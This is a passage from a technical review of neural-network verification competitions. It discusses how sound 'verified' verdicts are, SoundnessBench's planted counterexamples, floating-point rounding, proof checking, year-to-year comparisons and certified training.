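ARCH-COMP has no points, penalties or winner. Sasaki and colleagues state that the aim is "not to rank the results" but to present the range of existing tools, and they warn that the choice of benchmarks may favour some tools. The organisers run every tool on the same hardware and publish the code. The format lacks the competitive pressure of a ranking, but participants can attempt a modified problem and explain what they changed, which would be awkward in a contest with a single score.

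That freedom means a reader has to check the notes beside each result. CORA's table has 23 entries: 14 verified, 7 falsified and 2 unknown. One verified entry, the pendulum on a cart, has an asterisk because CORA completed the proof only after shrinking the range of starting states to 40 per cent of its original width in each of four dimensions. The proof therefore covers 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent, of the original starting states. Another tool, immrax, treats the network as reacting continuously, although the benchmarks specify a new command only at fixed intervals, so its results are for a slightly different problem from the other tools'.

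## Checking that a "verified" verdict is correct

VNN-COMP's organisers can check a reported counterexample by replaying it, but they have no such check for a reported proof. If two tools disagree, the rules require the one reporting a violation to provide a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the "verified" answer counts as correct.

In four of the 24 regular benchmarks of 2026, no tool found a valid counterexample. They are ViT, VGGNet16, yolo (a small object detector) and nn4sys (networks for databases and video streaming). α,β-CROWN reported 401 proofs on these four, a fifth of its 1,982 total. All 401 may be right, but the published results would not show it if some were wrong.

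The same rule gives full credit to answers that are not proofs. SobolBox, the sampling tool whose UNSAT answers are admittedly unsound, scored 100 on two benchmarks with 79 such answers. All 79 were correct, since other tools proved the same properties. NNV's developers say that one of their methods, which works better on large networks, gives only probabilistic guarantees. The results tables have a single "verified" column for all of these, so anyone counting proofs has to look up how each tool works.

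### The ViT benchmark in 2026

The ViT benchmark has 200 questions about two small vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. Each question is whether changing every pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 1/255 can alter the network's answer. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, claimed proofs for all 200 questions, so α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs earned a score of 61.5. Vibecheck reported 111 proofs, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20.

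The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had filtered out two kinds of images. It dropped every image it could attack successfully with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that most weakens the correct answer, using 1,000 random starting points with 100 steps each. As with CIFAR100, it also dropped the images that simple CROWN-style bounds could verify. The remaining questions are hard to refute and hard to prove, and the team warns that this version of the benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools.

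A program that printed "verified" for every question, without looking at the networks, would have earned 2,000 points on ViT, the same as ACT. To catch false proofs, the same team kept some images with known counterexamples in CIFAR100. There the program would gain 1,670 points on the 167 images for which nobody found a counterexample and lose 4,950 on the 33 for which somebody did, and its score would be 0.

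Ladner and colleagues do not say whether ACT's answers are right. ACT answered "verified" all 200 times, so it agrees with every proof by another tool, and at most 77 of its verdicts lack such a proof. Its developers say that it runs sample inputs through the network and checks that the results fall within the bounds it has computed, which exposes some errors. However, the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other benchmarks, seven of them on one about distorted handwritten digits. Neither fact is much evidence about its answers on transformers.

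A perfect score on the ViT benchmark has been wrong before. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported proving 100 per cent of the benchmark in the 2023 competition, and again no one produced a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. ACT is a different program, so this is not evidence against it.

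The overall ranking does not depend on whether ACT's 200 verdicts are correct, because all 13 tools would have finished in the same order without them. ACT's benchmark score is far more sensitive. Each refuted verdict would lower it by 160 points (the 10 ACT gained plus the penalty of 150), so five refutations would put ACT behind α,β-CROWN and 13 would reduce its score to 0. Until someone settles whether the verdicts are correct, the number of ViT properties that verifiers have proved is between about 123 and 200, and a report that gives only the higher figure should name the single tool behind it.

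### Tests with known answers

Checking a verifier is much easier when the right answers are known in advance. The SAT ReLU benchmark was built for this purpose from 3-SAT formulas encoded as networks. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, so he knew before any verifier ran that 50 of the properties were false and 50 were true.

Ordinary networks have no such answer key, so Zhou and colleagues trained networks with counterexamples hidden inside them. They started with random input points, gave each a random label, and set a box of permitted changes around each one. For half of the points, they also chose a second point near the edge of the box to serve as the counterexample. One part of the training objective pushed the network to mislabel this planted point, but only by a small margin, because a large margin would create a slope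 that an attack could follow. The other part trained the network to answer correctly at the points found by repeated attacks, both in the current round and in the previous few hundred. When they trained against only the latest attack, none of the planted points stayed hidden in their tests.

Finally, they attacked the finished networks much harder, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks, and discarded any instance in which an attack succeeded. Of 260 planted points in 26 networks, 206 survived. On the two networks they examined, the counterexamples were on average less than a thousandth of a unit from a correctly classified input, while the boxes extended 0.2 or 0.5 units in each direction. A verifier that reports "verified" on any of the 206 instances has made a mistake. Another 260 ordinary instances without planted points keep developers from assuming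 that every property is false.

Three established tools have "proved" properties that were false. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all nine false properties when they split on neurons. When they split the input, α,β-CROWN "proved" six and NeuralSAT three. The 2023 version of Marabou produced 29 false proofs, 19 of them on transformers. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced none.

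Zhou and colleagues traced the errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to auto_LiRPA, a library that both used to compute bounds. The library assumed that average-pooling layers, which replace each block of neighbouring values with its average, never use blocks that overlap or leave gaps. When they did, it silently computed bounds for a different network. The developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors was never found, though its developers suspected the way it interacts with the commercial optimiser Gurobi.

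The auto_LiRPA bug also weakens the common argument that a proof can be trusted because several tools agree on it. Two verifiers from different universities made the same mistake because they shared a library. SuperSimple uses that library too, and six of the 13 entrants in 2026 listed Gurobi as required or optional. Agreement is much better evidence when the tools share little code.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a tool can avoid mistakes by giving no answers. PyRAT made no mistakes on the average-pooling networks, but it also proved nothing there, even on the ordinary instances. α,β-CROWN likewise proved nothing on the two transformers in the set, so its clean record there is no evidence that its ViT proofs are correct. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately introduced errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large an error had to be before the benchmark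 detected it. They first made the tools silently skip a share of the cases in branch-and-bound. On the four networks they tried, no false proof appeared until the tools skipped at least 38 per cent, so a tool that skipped one case in ten would have passed. They then shrank the input region and the intermediate bounds, and false proofs appeared only when the shrinkage reached 26 to 50 per cent. Presumably the networks are so hard to verify that a slightly broken verifier still runs out of time before it can finish a false proof.

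In 2026, VNN-COMP included SAT ReLU and a newer version of SoundnessBench with two larger networks and 60 instances. The table gives the numbers of verified, falsified and penalised answers for selected tools.

| Tool | SoundnessBench (60 instances) | SAT ReLU (100 instances) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 / 45 / 1 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 / 39 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 / 7 / 0 | 39 / 50 / 0 |
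| NeuralSAT | 14 / 13 / 8 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| CORA | 14 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 49 / 1 |
| SuperSimple | 11 / 0 / 0 | 31 / 34 / 14 |
| ACT | no result | 1 / 50 / 0 |
| Agate | no result | 1 / 0 / 42 |

SuperSimple, which relies on PGD to find violations, found none of the planted counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. Plain attacks still miss these counterexamples, but the strongest verifiers now find most of them.

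α,β-CROWN answered all 60 questions and lost first place on its own team's benchmark because of a single penalised answer. If it had left that question blank, it would have had 590 points and a score of 100, instead of 440 points and 83. Since penalties also cover invalid counterexamples, this one does not establish that α,β-CROWN is unsound. The same uncertainty applies to NeuralSAT's eight penalties and SuperSimple's 14.

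Even here, the organisers relied on entrants to refute one another. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using known answers as the ground truth when a benchmark has them.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

A verifier can be free of bugs and still prove something false about the network as it runs on a computer. In the mathematics behind most verifiers, every weight and sum is an exact real number. But computers usually run networks in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation. Some specialised chips use 16 or 8 bits.

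Rounding makes the result of a calculation depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart and the added 1 is rounded away. Subtracting before adding gives 1. Two programs that run the same network but add up its terms in a different order can therefore produce different outputs.

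*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a property that holds in exact arithmetic but fails after rounding. The activation function SoftSign, defined as x/(1 + |x|), increases with x in exact arithmetic. At x = 15 it equals 15/16, or 0.9375. At x = 15.00000286 the denominator should be 16.00000286, but 32-bit numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, so the computer rounds it up to 16.00000381. The result is 0.93749994, which is less than 0.9375. A proof that the mathematical function never decreases therefore doesn't hold for the code.

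For most properties, errors of this size are harmless. The toy claim proved earlier, that y ≤ 2.5 when y is never more than 2, has a margin of 0.5, which rounding in the seventh digit cannot use up. The errors are dangerous when a property holds only barely or when someone has built the network to exploit rounding. Manino and colleagues cite published attacks of this kind and write that numerical discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many proofs by neural-network verifiers. A malicious supplier could build a network in which a safety condition depends on the 1 lost in the sum above. A verifier that reasons about real numbers would include the 1 and prove the property, but the running network would round it away.

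The verifier also rounds its own calculations. It can compensate by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the range it computes always contains the true value. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. In 2026 they entered it on a machine with a GPU, and it is unclear from the competition report which of PyRAT's proofs that claim covers.

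Counterexamples have a milder version of the same problem. While preparing the 2025 report, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one kind of hardware and satisfied it on another. Wu (2025) says in a message to the participants, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, that they therefore computed the results twice, once with no tolerance for numerical error and once with a small tolerance. The only change in the ranking was that NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

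Earlier editions had used a fixed tolerance, which can make a true property appear false. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, and the property is that the output is at most 1 for every input between 0 and 1. This property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input 1.00005 counts as permitted and appears to refute it. The organisers could therefore have accepted both a proof and a counterexample.

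Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output that the organisers compute from that input violates the requirement, any tool that answered "verified" loses points. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but the other tools aren't penalised. Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points in these borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Their reference calculation is rounded, and a different version of the software might classify some of the cases differently.

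A more thorough solution is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. General-purpose software verifiers can in principle do this. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs that range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct verdict for each program in advance, either by construction or from exhaustive testing. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one on 3 per cent, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. For now, a user has to choose between proofs about an idealised version of a fairly large network and unreliable verdicts about the actual code of a very small one.

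### Proofs that another program can check

If a verifier wrote down its reasoning, nobody would have to trust the verifier. For the toy network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a written proof of y ≤ 2.5 would list the three cases of the hand proof and add a recipe for each:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the straight line above the second gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Add half of "x₁ ≤ 1" and half of "−x₂ ≤ 1" to get y ≤ 2.
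- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂. Add "x₁ ≤ 1" and "x₂ ≤ 1" to get y ≤ 2.
- If both sums are at least 0, then y = 2x₁. Double "x₁ ≤ 1" to get y ≤ 2.

A checking program must confirm that the cases cover every input, that the equations match the network, and that the additions are correct. It does not search for a proof, so it can be short and slow and still be useful. It can also work in exact fractions, which removes the verifier's rounding errors. The average-pooling bug would have produced bounds that do not follow from the network, and an independent checker would have rejected them unless its author had made the same mistake. The proof would still describe the network in real numbers, so it would not show that the running code behaves as the mathematics does.

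The main drawback of recording a proof is its size. The proofs of property 1 for the ACAS Xu networks took about 37,000 splits per network, which produces about as many final cases. An undecided ReLU is usually described by three linear inequalities. If each inequality needs a multiplier in every case, a network with 300 neurons requires up to 900 numbers per case, or about 33 million in total. At eight bytes each, that is roughly 270 megabytes for one property of one tiny network. This is a crude upper estimate, since many of the multipliers would be zero and the bounds decide many neurons. Recording a justification for each case would also work against the speed of the leading verifiers, which comes partly from processing cases in large batches and then discarding them.

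Ladner and colleagues point to a growing body of research on such proofs, including work by Omri Isac and others in 2022 and more recent work by NeuralSAT's developers. Zhou and colleagues note that the 2022 approach works with only one verifier, so it cannot check verdicts from other groups' tools. A competition would need a common proof format that every entrant could produce, just as it needed common formats for networks and specifications.

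In SV-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers of ordinary software, tools accompany their verdicts with a "witness", a file that separate programs called validators use to try to confirm the result. If a tool reports a bug, the witness describes a path through the program that leads to it. If the tool reports that the program is correct, the witness records facts that help prove this, such as an upper limit on a variable each time the program repeats a loop. The validator still has to prove that these facts hold and that they are sufficient, so it does more work than a proof checker and can run out of time. But a wrong verdict survives only if both the verifier and the validator fail on the same problem.

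Neural-network verifiers could adopt this lighter approach without a full proof format. A tool could publish the splits it used, and a second verifier with different code could recompute the bound for each case without searching for the splits again. SV-COMP already covers the code of small neural networks, because NeuroCodeBench 2.0 joined its official benchmark set with the 2026 edition.

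## Comparing results from one year to the next

A sponsor who pays for better verifiers will eventually ask whether this year's tools can prove more than last year's, but a first-place finish doesn't show this. According to the University of Illinois' *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, α,β-CROWN won the competition for the fourth consecutive time in 2024, when it also came first on all 21 benchmarks. It won again in 2025 and 2026. A tool can keep winning whether it improves enormously or only slightly more than its rivals.

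The final score has the same weakness because it is relative to the best tool's points. Scores would not change if every entrant solved twice as many instances as the year before.

### How the 2026 contest differed from the one before

The contest itself also changes. The table compares the last two editions, using the reports by Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
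|---|---|---|
| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Regular benchmarks | 16 | 24 |
| Extended benchmarks | 9 | 6 |
| Highest possible regular score | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Tools on a machine with a GPU | 4 | 10 |

VGGNet16, the power-grid networks and ReluSplitter (a set of deliberately hardened networks) are among the extra regular benchmarks, but they were already in the extended track in 2025. The organisers also changed the rules, dropping the speed bonus in 2025 and rewriting the test for counterexamples in 2026.

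Rankings are as unreliable as scores. The verifier nnenum fell from sixth to eleventh and SobolBox from seventh to twelfth because five newcomers finished above them. Among the seven tools that competed in both years, they were still sixth and seventh. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth, although both reports list the same version of its code. The later entry may have been copied from the earlier report. If it is right, an unchanged program was overtaken by the newcomer Vibecheck and by PyRAT, which had moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU.

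### Matching the same questions

A fair comparison needs the same network, specification and time limit in both years. Anyone can check the published files for matching instances, but a shared benchmark name does not guarantee a match. CIFAR100 had four networks in 2022, and the current version keeps only two medium-sized ones. TinyImageNet, a similar set of 200 robustness questions about images from 200 classes, also dates from 2022, but its current files come from a 2024 version. Instances can be generated from a random seed, so two editions of a benchmark may contain different questions about the same networks. In the TLL benchmark (networks with a special lattice structure), the time limit determines how many networks are included.

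The next table shows how much the conditions matter.

| Benchmark | Earlier result | 2026 result | Change in conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Reluplex, 2017: 166 of 171 (97%) | Three tools: 186 of 186 (100%) | 15 more questions; often hours per question in 2017, at most 116 seconds in 2026 |
| CIFAR100 | No matching result: the 2022 version had four networks | α,β-CROWN: 160 of 200 (80%) | Two of the four networks remain |
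| ViT | Marabou, 2023: claimed 100%, later found unsound | ACT: claimed 200 of 200, unconfirmed; α,β-CROWN: 123 of 200 (62%) | Different tools, neither perfect result confirmed |
| Challenging certified training | α,β-CROWN in the proposer's own run: 42 of 60 (70%) | α,β-CROWN: 38 of 60 (63%) | Limit cut from 1,000 to about 360 seconds |

ACAS Xu allows the longest comparison, because its networks and properties date from 2017. The share solved rose by only three points, which greatly understates the gain. Reluplex took about 2.7 hours on average for each of its 41 proofs of property 1. In 2026, three tools settled that property on all 45 networks, including the four that Reluplex had not solved, in at most 116 seconds per network, making them more than 80 times as fast on average. Once the share solved approaches 100 per cent, only the time taken can still show progress, but developers have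 had less reason to reduce solving time since the speed bonus ended.

The two perfect results on ViT can't be used to measure progress, since one was wrong and nobody has confirmed the other. The best tool's share also tends to rise with the number of entrants, because with 13 instead of seven, there are more chances that one does unusually well or is unsound.

It is safer to compare a tool with its earlier version, on instances with identical files and time limits. The comparison should list the instances that only the new version solved and those that only the old version solved. A net gain of two could mean two new proofs, or 12 new proofs and 10 lost ones. The second case suggests that the developers changed settings rather than improved the method.

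### Benchmarks with nothing left to solve

In 2026 at least one tool solved every instance in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks (14 if ACT's ViT answers are right) and in all six extended ones. The fully solved benchmarks include ACAS Xu, safeNLP, VGGNet16 and SAT ReLU. They can still separate weak tools from strong ones or expose errors, but the best tools can improve their results on them only by answering faster.

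A perfect verifier would have solved only 209 more regular instances than α,β-CROWN, or 6.6 per cent. Two-thirds of those 209 come from ViT, CIFAR100 and the challenging certified training set. A goal of solving 10 per cent more instances than the 2026 winner would therefore be impossible on the 2026 benchmarks.

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University argue that many established instances are now too easy or too hard to distinguish between modern verifiers, and that the networks lack variety. As a remedy, they proposed ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites the network in an existing instance into an equivalent one on which the same property is harder to verify.

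"Destabilising" neurons, which means turning decided neurons into undecided ones, makes a network harder to verify. The number of undecided neurons affects difficulty far more than the size of the network. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) gives the example of a network with 1,000 ReLUs of which 100 require case-splitting, which will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all require it.

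A simple identity shows how a rewrite can destabilise a neuron without changing what the network computes. Suppose the total z entering a neuron always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is active throughout, so its output is exactly z. Now compute the total in a more roundabout way:

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

This holds for every z, so the network's answers stay the same. But z − 2 and 2 − z both range from −1 to 1, so the verifier has two undecided neurons where it had none. If it bounds each one between two straight lines, with a slope of one half for the lower line, it can conclude only that the output is at most z + 0.5. To recover the exact value, it has to split on whether z is above or below 2.

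The 2026 version contains 120 instances, made from older benchmarks such as ACAS Xu and small image classifiers. It includes both original and rewritten instances, and the rewritten ones get three times the time limit. The originals also help to catch errors. A rewrite cannot change whether a property is true, so a tool that proves the property on one network and refutes it on the other has made a mistake. The difficulty is artificial, though, so a verifier that recognised the added neurons could simplify them away and solve the instances easily, without having become any better at networks that people train for use.

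Konstantin Kaulen's challenging certified training set contains networks that nobody altered to make them harder to verify. For each of the six networks, Kaulen chose two questions that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that took it 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that it had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. The benchmark therefore has easy questions for weaker tools and unsolved ones for the best tools. But the difficulty levels are based on a single verifier, so a tool built on different principles might solve some of the hard questions quickly.

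Kaulen's underlying data also show why faster verifiers would matter outside the contest. On CIFAR-10 images with pixel changes of up to 2/255, one network classified 66.0 per cent of the test images correctly with a proof of robustness, and a wider version 60.3 per cent. The wider network might still be more robust, because α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6 per cent of the questions for the first network and 14.3 per cent for the wider one. The true figures could be as high as 72.6 per cent for the first and 74.6 per cent for the wider one.

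### Hardware and software in SAT solving

A gain in a matched comparison could come from a better algorithm, a faster machine, settings tuned to familiar benchmarks, or more careful programming. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tried to separate the first two causes for SAT solvers, programs that search for a solution to a logical formula. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer, giving each solver 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas.

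| Formulas solved | Grasp (1996) | zChaff (2001) | siege (2003) | Glucose (2016) | CaDiCaL (2019) | MapleSat (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 73 | 48 | 37 | 106 | 98 | 77 |
| 2019 computer | 76 | 71 | 93 | 188 | 190 | 195 |

On average, the old solvers solved 53 formulas on the old computer and 80 on the new one, while the new solvers solved 94 on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms mattered at least as much as in hardware. But the new solvers on the new computer averaged 191, a gain of 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains of 27 and 41. So roughly half of the improvement appeared only when the two were combined, and nobody can assign that half to hardware or software alone. One reason is that programmers write new solvers for the machines of their day.

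The choice of formulas also affects the result. Fichte and colleagues rejected a set from 1992–93 because a modern solver finished almost all of it in under a second per formula, and they rejected recent competition sets because many formulas were too large for the 1999 computer. Developers have often tuned their solvers on the set the team chose, which probably favours the newer solvers. The experiment also left out solvers that use many processors at once, since the 1999 computer could not run them properly.

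That last omission would be serious for neural network verification, because the leading verifiers gain much of their speed by processing thousands of cases at once on a GPU. A similar experiment could still compare successive versions of one tool on the same machine. This is practical for α,β-CROWN, whose team publishes a separate copy of its code for each competition. SAT researchers had more trouble finding old programs. Fichte and colleagues compare the search to "digging through a burnt library", and the source code of the solver siege seems to be lost.

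### New methods and tuned settings

Some gains do come from new mathematics. In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added a method called Clip-and-Verify. When a bound is too weak to prove the property over the whole region, the method uses it to rule out the part where the bound is strong enough. For the toy network from the first section, the straight-line bound was y ≤ x₁ + 2, which exceeds the threshold of 2.5 only where x₁ is above 0.5. The verifier can discard the rest of the square and redraw its lines for x₁ between 0.5 and 1. The new bound, y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8, is at most 2.4 there, which proves the claim without any case-splitting.

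The team reports that Clip-and-Verify more than halved both the number of cases and the total running time on one family of problems, which involves proving that a neural-network controller keeps a system stable. Since the team tested it within its own tool, this is better evidence of a mathematical advance than a rise in the standings. Other groups work on choosing which neuron to split next. A better choice leaves fewer cases to examine on any machine. *Learning to Split* (2025), for instance, describes a method that learns to choose by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward.

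Tuning is harder to detect. The names of 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks contain a year from 2022 to 2024, so developers have had two to four years to find good settings for them. A new random seed changes the individual questions but usually leaves the networks the same. Tuned settings help on similar networks but may not help on unfamiliar ones. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning, which may put it at a disadvantage in the contest but make its results a better guide to everyday use. Running every tool a second time with its default settings would measure the effect of tuning.

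### What Vibecheck's second place means

Careful programming can also produce a large gain, and Vibecheck is the clearest recent example. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they told an AI system what they wanted and let it write the program. They built it in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck finished ahead of tools that research groups had developed for years.

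Most of Vibecheck's methods were already known. It tunes the slopes of its straight lines as α-CROWN does. It uses zonotopes and star sets, two ways of describing all the values a layer can produce while keeping track of how the neurons depend on one another. For some problems it calls a general-purpose optimiser, which represents each undecided neuron by a variable that must be 0 or 1. Wehbe and Bak describe only one part, a branch-and-bound program for the GPU, as "maybe new".

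Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, a 2021 tool based on star sets, which allows a rough comparison within one laboratory. In 2026 nnenum proved 683 properties and Vibecheck proved 1,947. Some of the difference comes from nnenum running without a GPU and supporting fewer kinds of network. Still, the two researchers, with an AI assistant, built a near-winning tool largely by combining published ideas.

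A place in the top three may now be weak evidence of scientific progress, because a team may be able to reach it without a new theorem or algorithm. But if published methods can do this well when carefully implemented, then poor implementation was holding the field back, and cheaper programming could quickly give engineers stronger verifiers. A sponsor who wants working tools should count Vibecheck as a success, while one who wants to extend what anybody can prove should ask for instances that no earlier tool could solve, even with a longer time limit.

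AI-written code also makes soundness checks more important, because its developers may not have examined every line. Vibecheck had no penalised answers in 2026, which is encouraging but does not rule out errors.

### A benchmark for measuring progress

Ladner and colleagues list scored benchmarks "specifically designed for year-on-year progress tracking" among their ideas for future competitions, along with less tuning and a more rigorous evaluation of soundness. They do not propose a design for these benchmarks. Developers will tune their tools to the instances if the organisers reuse them every year, but results from different years stop being comparable if the instances change.

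One solution would be to keep the procedure for generating problems fixed, draw new networks and questions from it each year, and rerun last year's tools alongside the new ones. Both versions would run on the same machine with the same questions, which would be new to both, so a difference between them could not come from the hardware or from easier instances. The set would need many questions that no current tool can solve, or it would soon have too few unsolved questions left to measure progress, like the others. The extra computing time looks manageable. The time limits of all 30 benchmarks in 2026 add up to 147.5 hours, so rerunning an old verifier on everything would take one machine about six days at most.

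## Reading a certified radius

The competition's robustness benchmarks fix a distance in advance and test, for each image, whether a change of that size can alter the network's answer. The certified radius of an input is a distance within which a proof rules out any change of answer. Research papers usually summarize results for many inputs as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Readers cannot judge a claim of "66 per cent certified accuracy" without knowing that size, how the researchers measured distance, and how often the classifier is right on unchanged inputs.

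### Norm, radius and ordinary accuracy

A digital image is a list of colour values, three per pixel, which researchers usually scale from 0 to 1. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change to that list. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker limited to a radius of 2/255 can shift every value by up to two of its 255 steps. Under the ℓ₂ norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can make large changes to a few values or small changes to many. With an ℓ₂ radius of 1, an attacker can change one value by all 255 steps, ten values by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

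The two norms give very different numbers for similar guarantees. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Shifting all of them by 2/255 produces an ℓ₂ change of (2/255) × √3072, or about 0.43, so an ℓ₂ certificate of 0.44 covers everything that an ℓ∞ certificate of 2/255 covers. But an ℓ∞ certificate of 2/255 implies an ℓ₂ radius of only about 0.008, because an attacker could put the whole ℓ₂ change into one value.

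A certified radius can also be misread if its units are unclear, because many researchers rescale pixel values before the network receives them. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, normalises CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet images with the mean and standard deviation of the dataset. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 0.5 in the network's units is 0.125 on the original scale.

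Ordinary accuracy matters because a useless classifier can have an enormous radius. A program that answers "cat" for every picture has an unlimited radius, so its average radius would make it look like the most robust classifier. Its certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, which has equal numbers of images from ten classes, is 10 per cent at every radius, because certified accuracy counts only correct answers. But two classifiers with 60 per cent certified accuracy can still differ greatly if one is right on 62 per cent of unchanged images and the other on 85 per cent.

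### Training a network to be provable

One way to get good certified accuracy is to train the network so that a verifier can prove things about it. Training reduces a "loss", a number that is large when the network's answers are wrong. Adversarial training attacks each training image, for instance with PGD, and reduces the loss on the attacked version. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) explains that the resulting networks resist attacks well, but verifiers can't certify them in a reasonable time. Certified training instead uses bound propagation to calculate the worst output that might occur within the radius, and reduces the loss for that output.

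A variant of the toy network from the first section shows why this lowers ordinary accuracy. Let the output be ReLU(x₁ + wx₂) + ReLU(x₁ − wx₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1 and a weight w between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 2 for every w. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2(1 + w), which is 4 at w = 1 and equals the true maximum only at w = 0. Training against the interval bound therefore pushes w toward zero. At w = 0 the network is easy to verify, but it ignores x₂ even if x₂ would help it classify.

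Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, yet they have worked better in training than tighter ones, which De Palma attributes to their being smoother and more continuous. More recent methods mix them with attacks. MTL-IBP minimises

α × (loss from the interval bound) + (1 − α) × (loss on the attacked image),

where a larger α makes the network easier to verify. SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box around an attacked image. A verifier that splits cases then has to supply the proofs.

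The six networks in the "challenging certified training" benchmark were also trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report the networks' results, with all radii in the ℓ∞ norm. The last column, the ordinary accuracy minus the two columns before it, is the share of images that the network classified correctly but for which α,β-CROWN found a counterexample.

| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Correct but refuted |
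|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

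The standard network trained for 8/255 misclassifies 43 per cent of unmodified images, although there are only ten classes and networks trained purely for accuracy get well over 90 per cent right. Few users would accept that error rate for a guarantee covering about a third of their images. TinyImageNet's figures look worse, but it has 200 classes, so random guessing is right only 0.5 per cent of the time.

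Timeouts show whether the verifier or the network limits the result. At 2/255, a better verifier could still improve the result considerably. At 8/255, it could add less than 1.4 points, because α,β-CROWN has already found real counterexamples for most of the images it did not verify, so larger gains have to come from training.

### How much certified training has improved

Adjusting α trades a method's ordinary accuracy against the number of proofs it yields, so comparing methods at one setting each can favour whichever happens to have a convenient setting. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared the full trade-off curves instead. They tuned four main methods with an automated search of 300 trials per benchmark and kept the settings that no other setting beat on both ordinary and certified accuracy.

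Much of the apparent progress came from better tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP (2020) gained nearly six percentage points of ordinary accuracy over its best published result. At 8/255, plain interval training from around 2018 still produced some of the best-performing configurations, and Kaulen and colleagues describe the gains since then as marginal. Newer methods did better at smaller radii, where SABR had the best ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP the strongest guarantees. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP beat earlier results by about two points on both measures. *CTBENCH* (2024) had already found that the advantage of recent methods shrinks considerably when older ones are well tuned.

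Many groups choose their settings on the same test images they report, which makes the results look better than they would on new images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images for tuning, and every curve was worse. The published figures, probably including those in the table above, are therefore somewhat optimistic.

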